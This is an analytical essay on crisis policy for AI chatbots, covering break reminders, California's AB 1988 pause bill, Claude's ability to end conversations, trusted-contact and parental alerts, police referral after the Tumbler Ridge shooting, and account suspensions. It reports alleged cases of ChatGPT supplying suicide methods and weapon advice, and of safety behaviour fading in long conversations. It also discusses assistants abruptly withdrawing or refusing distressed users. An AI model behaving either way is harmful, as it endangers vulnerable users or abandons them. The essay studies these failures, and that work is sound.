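Break reminders are usually triggered by elapsed time. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) explains. At Adam Raine's alleged rate of nearly four hours a day, a user would see about one reminder a day, regardless of what he wrote. A reminder that arrives just after a disclosure may also sound like a request to go away. The software could reword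 it to suggest finding somebody to sit with.

In September 2026, California's governor signed a law named after Raine that goes further and limits how long minors may talk to chatbots, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies will need a plan for teenagers who reach the limit while talking about suicide.

### The same request, before and after

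Suppose a woman asks an assistant to find her a remote cabin with no phone signal for the weekend. If the assistant knows nothing else about her, it should find some cabins. It might suggest that she tell a friend where she'll be, but asking about suicide would be bizarre.

Now suppose that an hour earlier she had asked for help with letters for her children to open "when I'm gone", and had written that she couldn't face another month. Her request for a cabin is worded the same, but the assistant should no longer answer it with a list. It could write, "I don't want to look for somewhere that isolated until I've asked about what you told me earlier. Are you thinking about killing yourself this weekend?"

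This reply refuses one thing, gives the reason and asks her a question. If she says yes, the assistant should keep talking to her, ask whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out, and help her reach a crisis line or someone who can come over. It should not go back to discussing cabins just because she changes the subject. If she instead explains that she has cancer, that she meant another month of chemotherapy, and that her sister is coming too, the assistant can help with the trip, perhaps favouring a cabin with a landline. It should also return to ordinary answers, since giving crisis advice after the danger has passed is a failure too.

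The assistant could instead show her only cabins with good reception, without saying why. That avoids an awkward question but leaves her alone with whatever she is planning. It could also give her a helpline number and decline to discuss travel. That would give her no more dangerous information than the better reply, but she might conclude that mentioning the letters had been a mistake.

### When protection becomes withdrawal

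Judd and colleagues looked for this kind of retreat in OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. In July 2025, 43 mental health professionals and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with the model. Each client made seven statements, each disclosing one risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or self-injury without suicidal intent. The participants put the statements into their own words, then judged every reply on five points, including whether it invited the person to keep talking about the problem.

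Only 14% of the 829 replies included an invitation. The estimated chance of an invitation ranged from about 20% after a statement about hopelessness to 5% after one about self-injury, although that difference was not statistically significant. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When self-injury was the seventh disclosure, the estimated chance was 0.8% (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 3.5%), about a sixth of the chance when it was the first.

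A user would typically have received a sympathetic reply that closed the subject. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, and it became more likely to name the risk as disclosures accumulated. It pointed to a specific resource, such as a helpline, in 41% of replies.

The study can't show that the disclosures caused the retreat, because their number rose with every turn. The model might also have stopped inviting people to talk after seven messages about gardening. The five sequences were a small sample of the 5,040 possible orders, and because clinicians played the clients, the study can't show how a person in distress would have felt. OLMo-2-32b roughly matched GPT-4o mini on academic tests, so it was far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026. The percentages probably won't carry over to other assistants, but a company could use the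 same measure by counting invitations to continue before and after any change meant to make its assistant safer.

Inviting the user to keep talking is not always right. An assistant that ends every reply with a question may keep a lonely person typing at three in the morning, when she would be better off asleep or with a friend.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden safety intervention can itself harm someone who is already vulnerable, an effect they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Their main example is an anonymous social media post by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted. The user described feeling isolated and helpless afterwards. Ni and Yang compare this with psychotherapy, where ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment.

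The December 2025 paper relies on argument and on users' reports of feeling rejected, and Ni and Yang present its claim as a hypothesis to test. People who felt rejected are probably more likely to post about it than people who weren't bothered and called a friend. The reports show that some users feel hurt, but not how many, or whether the hurt leads to self-harm.

Ni and Yang propose that an assistant explain its limits before any crisis. When a rule later applies, the assistant should acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the limit in plain words, offer two to four safe options and make clear that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the user did. Most of this takes little effort and is hard to object to. But in some of their sample wording, the assistant asks how the user feels about hearing its rules, which is too slow for an emergency. Someone who means to act tonight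 first needs to be asked about their safety and given a crisis line's number.

They also accept that a therapist can restrict a patient in a crisis without abandoning them, because the therapist stays involved. An enforced pause should be judged the same way, by who is with the user while the assistant is silent.

### California's crisis interruption pause

In February 2026, California Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act. The bill would have required pauses on companion chatbots, which in the privacy committee's view can include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

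The bill defined a *crisis interruption pause* as a suspension of the chatbot's replies, designed to disrupt the user's rumination (dwelling on the same distressing thoughts) and encourage them to seek human support. The pause required a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that, in context, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, rather than keyword detection alone.

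After the first such statement, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress and show contact details for 988, the American suicide and crisis line. It would also warn the user that a second statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation. After the second, it would stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do under the company's published policy. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment or give the user an assessment of their risk.

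According to the bill's findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), moments of suicidal or violent intent often involve acute distress and narrowed thinking rather than a settled decision, so a timed break may let the impulse weaken. The findings cite crisis counselling research but don't name a study. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the bill's sponsor, argued that human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes.

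That is a good argument for connecting users quickly with a person, but a weaker one for pausing the conversation. During the pause, the user would see a phone number but would still have to call it. The moderator had to read the conversation but did not have to speak to the user.

The amended bill also set no limit on how long the user might wait. In the February version, the pause lasted 20 minutes. The April amendment replaced that fixed time with human review, which adds judgement but makes the length of the pause depend on staffing. Suppose a chatbot had 10 million weekly users in California. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, 15,000 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If half of them triggered a pause, moderators would have to review about 45 conversations an hour, day and night, not counting false alarms.

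Mental health organizations and family doctors supported the bill, and its critics mostly objected to its definitions and procedures. The privacy committee's analysis recorded one registered opponent, the California Broadband & Video Association. The association considered the bill's definition of "companion chatbot" too broad and preferred New York's, which covers software designed, marketed or optimized to simulate a sustained relationship. Such a definition might exclude a general-purpose assistant like the one Adam Raine used. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) raised a concern passed on by Pellerin that the term "credible crisis expression" might also be too broad, and that low-risk remarks could therefore lead to pauses.

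In June, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, added that human review could expose private conversations and that fixed procedures would stop companies from adapting as clinical practice improved. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the bill, but it reports that the board's staff asked Pellerin whether moderators would need training in suicide response, why the window was 72 hours, and whether the review could have a time limit.

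The trigger would also have worked badly with a direct question about safety. Suppose a user writes that he wants to die and gets the first warning, and the assistant then asks whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight. If he says yes, that counts as a second crisis statement and the replies stop. He knows this from the warning, so he has a reason to say no even if that is untrue. A better rule would exempt answers to the assistant's questions, or count only signs that the danger is growing.

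Two other features of the bill fit poorly with a graduated policy. It set the same minimum response for a first message about a vague wish to die as for one describing a plan for that night. It also used one procedure for people who might harm themselves and people who might harm others, and listed account cancellation as a possible outcome for both.

Two Assembly committees approved the bill, by 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026). It passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled in June. The bill appears to have lapsed when the session ended on 31 August, a date given in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). SB 1119, the law named after Raine, did pass. It sets time limits and requires mental health resources and safety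 plans for chatbots.

### Claude's ability to end a conversation

When an assistant ends a conversation, the user can't continue it but can start another. By contrast, a refusal lets the user ask for something else in the same conversation, and closing an account prevents the user from returning. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps, according to its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025).

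Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly as a precaution in case Claude has welfare that matters morally, which the company considers highly uncertain. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic describes as apparent distress when users sought harmful content, such as sexual content involving minors or information for large-scale violence. It tended to end these conversations when it could.

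Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. The user can't send new messages in that conversation, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic expected very few people to encounter the feature. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to provoke it into ending a conversation.

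Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. If a man insults Claude for an hour and then writes that he has a knife and is going to his brother-in-law's house, Claude should keep talking. Ending the conversation would do little to protect the brother-in-law, since the man could open a new one within seconds.

With the word "imminent", the exception may leave out a user who is abusive and has thought about suicide for months but has no plan. He could easily take an ended conversation as one more rejection. A policy for distress should protect him too, and let Claude refuse to respond to the insults while still answering anything he writes about himself.

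### Whether to stay or stop

Anthropic lets the model decide whether to end a conversation and tells it to stay with people in immediate danger. The Raines want nearly the opposite, a rule that automatically ends any conversation in which suicide or self-harm methods come up. That rule would apply most often to people in distress.

One reason for an automatic stop is distrust of the model's judgement, especially in long conversations, where OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken. By the Raines' account, the same assistant gave their son both crisis resources and dangerous information. If a conversation had ended when a method was first mentioned, the assistant could not have gone on to supply one in that conversation. An auditor can also check such a rule easily. And if a teenager has come to rely on a chatbot above everyone else, a stop might lead him back to people who can be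 with him in person.

One argument for continuing the conversation is that the user may still be in danger after it ends. The user may have told nobody except the assistant. If the conversation continues, the assistant can refuse to discuss a method, ask who is nearby and notice if the user gets worse. If the assistant ends it, the user can open a new chat or an app with weaker safeguards, having learned not to mention suicide. A rule that ends conversations when suicide comes up would also cut off a father who asks which medicines to lock away because his daughter has threatened an overdose.

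An assistant could provide much of the protection the Raines want by refusing to discuss methods, without ending the conversation. Their best reply is that the assistant did not refuse consistently. The disagreement is therefore largely about how reliably an assistant can refuse to discuss methods while it continues to talk about everything else.

Present evidence suggests that an assistant should keep talking with a user in distress if it can respond well. If it can't, it should bring in a better model or a person sooner. If neither is available, a short pause with a crisis line on the screen may do less harm than continuing. An enforced pause makes most sense when someone joins the user during it. Ending the conversation is better suited to persistent misuse, because the user then loses little that the company ought to provide.

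Tests of long conversations could help settle whether an assistant should keep talking. Suppose that continuing does 1 unit of good on average, and that supplying a method does 200 units of harm. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the assistant supplies a method in fewer than 1 in 200 of these conversations. These weights are invented, but a company could measure how often each model fails, both early in a conversation and hundreds of messages later. Whether continuing is worthwhile could differ between models.

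The effect of stopping a conversation also depends on what people do afterward. A company can see how many users open a new chat within the hour, and how many ask for the same thing without mentioning suicide. With a crisis line's cooperation, it could also count how many get through to a counsellor. A randomized trial could give all participants the same refusals and crisis information, then compare the effects of continuing the conversation, pausing it briefly, and pausing it while a counsellor joins.

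The best outcome to measure would be suicide attempts, which are rare. If 1 in 1,000 participants made an attempt in the following week, a trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction. More than enough ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent each week to fill such a trial, but it would be hard to get their consent and to learn what happened to them after they closed the app.

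## Bringing in other people

A handoff brings in someone who can do what an assistant can't, such as sit with a user through the night or take the pills out of the house. Handoffs differ mainly in who learns about the danger and whether the user has agreed to the handoff.

| Handoff | Who learns about the danger | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | Nobody, unless the user gets in touch | The user's, at the time |
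| Live transfer | A counsellor, straight away | The user's, at the time |
| Contact chosen in advance | A friend or relative | The user's and the contact's, given earlier |
| Parental alert | A parent | The family's, when it links the accounts |
| Human review | The company's staff | None beyond the terms of service |
| Police referral | The police, and perhaps the user's household | None |

Human review is easy to overlook because users seldom see it, but it usually comes before an alert to a relative or the police. A reviewer's mistake can therefore lead to the wrong decision about whether to alert them.

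### Helplines, live transfers and follow-up

Early in 2026, most AI companies offered only a helpline. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared the companies' published policies as of that February in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies. Anthropic used a classifier that triggered a crisis banner. Under Google's policy, Gemini redirected the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Meta supplied optional software that other developers could use to block replies or show banners. ChatGPT gave helpline details and grounding exercises, which turn a person's attention to their surroundings. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected a user at risk of self-harm directly to a person or reported such users to the police.

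Few people accepted the help that Pornhub offered with its warning. People in crisis may be more willing to ask for help than people searching for illegal images, but a company can't tell whether they are if it counts only the banners it has shown.

In health care, a *warm handoff* means that one provider puts the patient directly in touch with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. An assistant could do something similar by opening a text chat with a counsellor in the same window and passing on a summary that the user has approved, so that she would not have to start again with a stranger. The supply of counsellors limits how often this could happen. If one in a hundred of the ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent accepted a transfer, helplines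 would get about 13,500 extra conversations a week.

Some of the better evidence for doing more than giving someone a phone number comes from emergency departments. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care of Suicidal Patients Treated in the Emergency Department* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,640 patients at nine American hospitals for veterans. At five of the hospitals, staff helped each patient write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and then phoned at least twice after the patient went home. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the four hospitals that gave usual care. If the programme caused the difference, it prevented suicidal behaviour in about one patient in 44. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences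 between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

Brief contact alone looks weaker. *Letters, green cards, telephone calls and postcards* (Milner et al., 2015) pooled trials of short supportive messages sent to people who had harmed themselves or attempted suicide. The people who got the messages were not significantly less likely to harm themselves again or die by suicide, although they harmed themselves fewer times on average.

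There is therefore more evidence for having an assistant help a user write a plan and ask about it the next day than for having it show the same banner twice. But in the American study, hospital staff called patients who had come in for treatment. A message from software may matter less to a user, and most assistants wait for the user to write first.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a handoff for adults in which a friend or relative makes the follow-up call. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

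1. The user names one adult in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose somebody else.
3. Automated software looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If the software finds some, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
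5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or in-app message. It gives only the general reason, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on having that conversation. It includes no chat details or transcripts.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

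Advance consent and leaving out the transcript both make a false alarm less harmful, so an alert is worth sending at a lower probability of real risk. The 23% threshold for alerting a relative assumed that a correct alert does 100 units of good and a false one does 30 units of harm. If consent and a limited message cut the harm to 10 units, the threshold falls to about 9%. A single flag from the hypothetical detector, which meant an 11% chance of real risk, would then be enough. OpenAI still has a person check every case, which is wise while nobody knows how contacts react to a mistaken alert.

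ChatGPT notifies the user before anyone reviews the conversation, so some users will get the notice because the software mistook a song lyric for a sign of risk. But the notice also lets a woman tell her sister herself, which is probably the best result the feature can have. She could instead use the hour to remove her sister from the settings. OpenAI could prevent this by delaying removals by a day, but fewer people would sign up if they couldn't remove a contact immediately.

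An hour is fast for human review but too slow for somebody who has already taken an overdose and needs an ambulance. OpenAI presents the alert as a supplement to crisis lines and emergency services.

The procedure is weakest after the message goes out. The only contact may be asleep, and the announcement describes no further step if that person doesn't respond. An escalation policy would add a step, such as messaging a second contact or asking the user in the morning whether anyone had called.

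Some of the people who most need an emergency contact may never name one. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani et al., 2025) reports a survey of 53 people who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening others. Someone with that fear is unlikely to name a friend to receive alerts. The paper also draws on interviews with 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential in a crisis, and it recommends that assistants prepare users to reach out. The assistant might ask who would want to know, then help draft a two-line text.

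### Parental alerts

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can get a similar alert. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software and trained reviewers look for possible signs of acute distress, and that OpenAI may then alert parents by email, text message and push notification. Parents can't read the conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, and that the company is working on notices for paused accounts.

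An adult chooses a trusted contact, but a teenager gets whichever parent linked the accounts. That parent is usually the right person to alert, because a parent can lock away medicines, stay home from work and make a doctor's appointment, which a sixteen-year-old friend cannot do. But if a boy has written that he wants to die because his father beats him, an alert to the father could make things worse that same evening. Reviewers therefore need the authority to withhold the alert, and they need another adult or service to contact instead. Alerts about violence need the same check, since the teenager may be threatening the parent.

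Parental alerts also cover only teenagers with linked accounts. Since August 2026, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes, the company has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections, but this does not give it a parent to notify. Teenagers with inattentive parents are probably the least likely to have linked accounts.

### When people stop talking

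Many people in crisis are afraid of what will happen if they tell someone. Saltz and Leibowicz describe the fear of "active rescue", in which a helpline or clinician sends police or medical staff, and the person is sometimes hospitalized against their will. Some people avoid helplines for this reason. Active rescue is also more dangerous for members of minority groups who are more likely to face police violence. This account draws partly on consultations with practitioners and people who have been suicidal, so it helps explain why some people stay silent but doesn't estimate how many do.

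Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 psychotherapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital, and some expected to be hospitalized even for mild thoughts. The study doesn't measure how common concealment is, because it sampled only clients who had concealed something, but it supports telling users beforehand exactly what will and won't lead to outside contact.

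OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Whether that is right depends on how many lives police referrals would save and how many would be lost because users stopped confiding. Nobody seems to have measured either. Suppose 1,000 users would confide a suicidal plan, and calling the police about them would save two lives, but the policy would also lead 100 of them to say nothing. The policy would then cause more deaths than it prevents if confiding would have saved more than two of those 100.

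For suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's rule seems a reasonable default, since the assistant can still use milder handoffs and the people who would suffer an unwanted police visit know well the harm it does. A user who has already taken an overdose is a harder case. The assistant should urge her to call an ambulance and ask whether someone nearby can call for her. If she refuses and the company knows where she is, respecting her privacy may mean letting her die. A policy should decide in advance what the company will do in that case and tell users.

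### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

When the danger is to someone else, the user's consent can no longer determine whether other people are brought in. OpenAI faced such a case in June 2025, when its software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that staff debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for doing so, and the company banned the account without telling anyone outside.

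On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people and then herself. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home before going to the local secondary school (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). There she killed five students and an educational assistant (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

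In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a later Mother Jones investigation alleging that, in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

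CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that police had dealt with the shooter several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. OpenAI knew about her ChatGPT messages, but before the shooting neither the company nor the police knew about both the messages and the apprehensions.

O'Leary also wrote in the letter that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI with difficult cases, and that a case can now qualify for referral even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would have referred the June account to the police. She said the work with experts began "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If the criteria had also changed by then, reviewing recently closed cases might have caught this one. Solomon later demanded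 that OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). When a company loosens its criteria for referral, it should reopen old cases without waiting for a minister to ask.

### Credible, imminent and repeated

The "credible and imminent" rule requires an attack to be both likely and soon. Staff debated the account about eight months before the shooting. A reviewer who was sure that Van Rootselaar would eventually kill someone could therefore have applied the rule correctly and still not called the police.

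A company should act faster when an attack is imminent, but it has more time to prevent one that is further off. The best argument for requiring imminence before alerting anyone is that most people who write about violence never commit any, so a company can wait and watch. This argument holds only if someone keeps watching. OpenAI closed the account, missed the new one and alerted nobody, so there was no earlier record to which any later signals could be added.

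A stated target, weapon and time justify an immediate call, but a policy shouldn't require them. Suppose a user writes a revenge fantasy one week, asks the next how quickly police reached a past school shooting, and in the third asks about the doors of his own school. Separate reviewers could reasonably dismiss each message, but a reviewer who saw all three should be alarmed because they move from a fantasy towards a real place. Repeated signals should therefore prompt someone to read the whole history.

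A policy also needs a step between banning the account and making an emergency call. For a threat that looks credible but not imminent, the company could consult a specialist in threat assessment, who could ask the local police whether they know the person without sending officers to the door. In Tumbler Ridge, asking should have turned up the earlier apprehensions, though it might not have prevented the shooting, since the police had intervened before. It would also have disclosed a teenager's name and private writing to the police on uncertain evidence, which harms the teenager's privacy even when it is the right decision.

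Hindsight makes the case look clearer than it was. OpenAI has not published how many accounts resembled this one in June 2025. If there were a thousand, referring them all would have meant police inquiries into perhaps 999 people who were never going to shoot anyone. The case is good evidence against requiring a threat to be imminent, but it can't show how likely an attack must be before a company should tell the police.

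OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. Bot Mutiny points out that it also gave no outcomes, so 200 could be far too many or far too few. For scale, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of the year. OpenAI plans to publish its first regular safety report early in 2027.

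### Who sets the threshold

Seven families of victims sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Bond quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calling it "absolutely false" that the team's head was involved in the decision, and denying that public relations played any part. The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police* reports that British Columbia and the local school district also sued. No court has ruled on these allegations. A written policy could make such disputes easier to resolve by naming who may refer a case, keeping communications staff out of the decision, and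 requiring a record of any reviewer's disagreement.

Canadian law does not require AI companies to report threats they detect. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues that it should, since banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients. A company that sets its own threshold for reporting and faces no penalty for getting it wrong has an incentive to do nothing.

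*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) opposes a lower threshold for reporting users to the police. If chatbot companies had to report suspicious messages, the same duty could extend to email, texts and documents stored online, and people could face police investigations over private writing. Geist would make companies disclose their reporting standards and publish yearly totals of their reports to the police. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

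Geist is more persuasive about how low the threshold should be, and Giansante about who should set it. The comparison with banks also supports Geist more than it first appears to, because banks report to a financial intelligence agency, whose analysts review the reports before any police officer does. A law could keep the bar for contacting the police high, require companies to send less urgent cases to independent experts, and make them publish the criteria for both. Giansante reports that Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to notify the police.

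Outsiders still have little information for judging the original decision. Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents in an investigation that began with questions about its policies and Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT. The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI asked a court in October to review that order.

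## Account limits and how they end

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, but she kept using ChatGPT through a second one. Other limits fail because they stay in place long after the reason for them has gone. A policy therefore has to specify the start and end of a limit with equal care.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can do to an account

As of November 2026, OpenAI distinguishes between warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures. Warnings leave access intact. Anthropic can apply stricter filters to an account without removing access, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*.

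| Limit | What can bring it on | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filters (Anthropic) | Repeated violations | After a period of few or no violations |
| Temporary safety suspension (OpenAI) | For example, several conversations that dwell on violence | When the time is up, or on appeal |
| Closure (OpenAI) | A serious violation, or repeated ones after a warning | Only on appeal |
| Ban (Anthropic) | Repeated violations, a breach of the terms of service, or an account opened from an unsupported location | Only on appeal |

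OpenAI has separate help pages for suspensions over violence and over child sexual abuse material. It announced its current approach to violence on 30 October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems preoccupied with violence or with seriously hurting someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. According to Bot Mutiny, the announcement gave no figures for conversations ended or accounts paused.

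This looks milder than OpenAI's position in April. The company said then that it aimed to revoke access immediately once it determined that a user had committed a "bannable offense", and that it had zero tolerance for using its tools to assist violence. The two rules can coexist because they apply to different findings. A user who broods about revenge night after night may get a pause, while one who asks for help with an attack loses the account the first time. It can be hard to tell brooding from planning. If software imposes and lifts a pause by itself, a growing danger could also go unnoticed, so a reviewer should look at the case before the pause ends.

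Penalties involving child sexual abuse material are also graduated. Someone who seeks it through ChatGPT may get a warning and perhaps a temporary suspension, and may lose the account permanently for repeated violations, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 lists uploading such material among the egregious violations that lead to account closure. The lighter response to requests may be justified because a request is easier to misread than a file. A journalist asking about a notorious abuse trial could trigger the same filter as an offender, while a file that matches a known abuse image is rarely ambiguous.

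The transparency report also describes an automated system that tracked each account's violations and warned users that they might lose their accounts. Trained staff had typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to closure.

Anthropic comes closest to publishing a rule for when to ease restrictions. It applies stricter filters, which make its detection software more sensitive, to users who repeatedly break the rules, and removes them after a period of "no or few violations". Allowing a few violations is sensible because even an innocent user will occasionally set off a filter.

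But a stricter filter could prolong an account's restriction by producing more false flags. Suppose the ordinary filter wrongly flags 1% of a novelist's messages and the stricter one wrongly flags 3%. If she sends 200 messages a month, her flags rise from two to six. A company that counted those flags as violations and required fewer than four a month would never return her to the ordinary filter, even though her writing hadn't changed. The company should therefore use the ordinary filter to decide whether she has improved, or have someone check the flags.

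### Two experiments on Roblox

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published experiments on how long a limit should last. The best evidence comes from two randomized experiments on Roblox, an online gaming platform, that Gleason and two colleagues ran from 19 July to 14 August 2024. All three worked for Roblox at the time.

The first experiment included 511,304 users who had just committed their first violation in a month. Half got a one-hour suspension and half a one-day suspension. By the end, 27.0% of the one-hour group and 25.2% of the one-day group had broken the rules again, a relative fall of 6.7%. The second experiment included 262,745 users on their second violation in a month. The reoffending rate was 47.2% after a one-day suspension and 43.4% after a three-day one, a relative fall of 8.1%.

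Most penalty systems start mildly and save severity for people who keep offending. The first experiment seems to contradict that approach, because the longer suspension had its largest relative effect on people who had never broken a rule before:

| Earlier violations | Reoffended after one hour's suspension | Reoffended after one day's suspension | Relative fall | Fewer reoffenders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
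| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 16 |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 9.0% | 19 |
| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 18 |

The last column shows that the extra 23 hours stopped about the same number of people in each group. The percentages differ mainly because frequent offenders started from a much higher rate. A platform therefore can't justify reserving long suspensions for frequent offenders by claiming that they do more good in that group. The experiment also doesn't show that a first penalty should be severe.

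A mild first penalty spares people who don't need a longer one. Of every 1,000 first-time violators suspended for an hour, 872 did not reoffend during the experiment. Suspending them for a day would not have improved on that, and some were probably innocent. First-time violators also spent 5.1% less time on Roblox after the longer suspension, while frequent offenders spent about as much time there as before. Nearly 400 of every 1,000 frequent offenders broke the rules again even after a full day's suspension, so they may need a different response rather than a longer suspension. Gleason and colleagues suggest that stronger measures may be necessary at some point, but note that researchers disagree about whether penalties should rise with each offence.

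Three weeks after the suspensions began, the effect had faded to a relative reduction of 3.1% in the first experiment and 4.6% in the second. Even these figures may overstate how long a suspension changes behaviour, because they count everyone who had reoffended at any time since it started. Between one week and three weeks, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.9 percentage points to 1.2 in the first experiment and from 4.7 to 2.9 in the second. The comparison is rough because the later figures exclude users who entered the experiment too late to be counted at three weeks, but it suggests that longer suspensions delayed some violations without preventing them.

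Neither experiment had a group that got only a warning, so they can't show whether suspending people works better than warning them. Both experiments also left out the most serious violations. All the cases began with reports from other users, but in most conversations with an AI assistant, nobody else is present to report anything.

### Second accounts

Many Roblox users seem to have got around their suspensions. If nobody could, reoffending would have dropped by 100% in the period after the shorter suspension ended and before the longer one did. It dropped by only 33% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. Gleason and colleagues conclude that users probably switched to other accounts.

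They had prepared for this by randomizing people rather than accounts, using Roblox's software to group accounts that seemed to belong to one person. Offences on accounts the software failed to link would still be missing from the results. If a three-day suspension drives more people to open such accounts than a one-day suspension does, the longer one will look more effective than it is.

YouTube forbids restricted users from using or creating another channel to get around a restriction, and may close all their channels if they do. OpenAI said in April that a ban may extend to the user's other accounts and include steps to stop them from opening new ones. Enforcing these rules requires some way to recognize a person, such as a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. Stronger checks would catch more returning users, but everyone else would also have to give up some privacy.

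An account limit is most effective against someone who values the account. A student with a year of saved work may change his behaviour to keep it, but a man planning an attack loses little by opening a new account or moving to another company's assistant. Closing his account can add protection, but the assistant still has to refuse reliably to help with the attack, because refusal protects people whichever account he uses.

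### When a penalty expires

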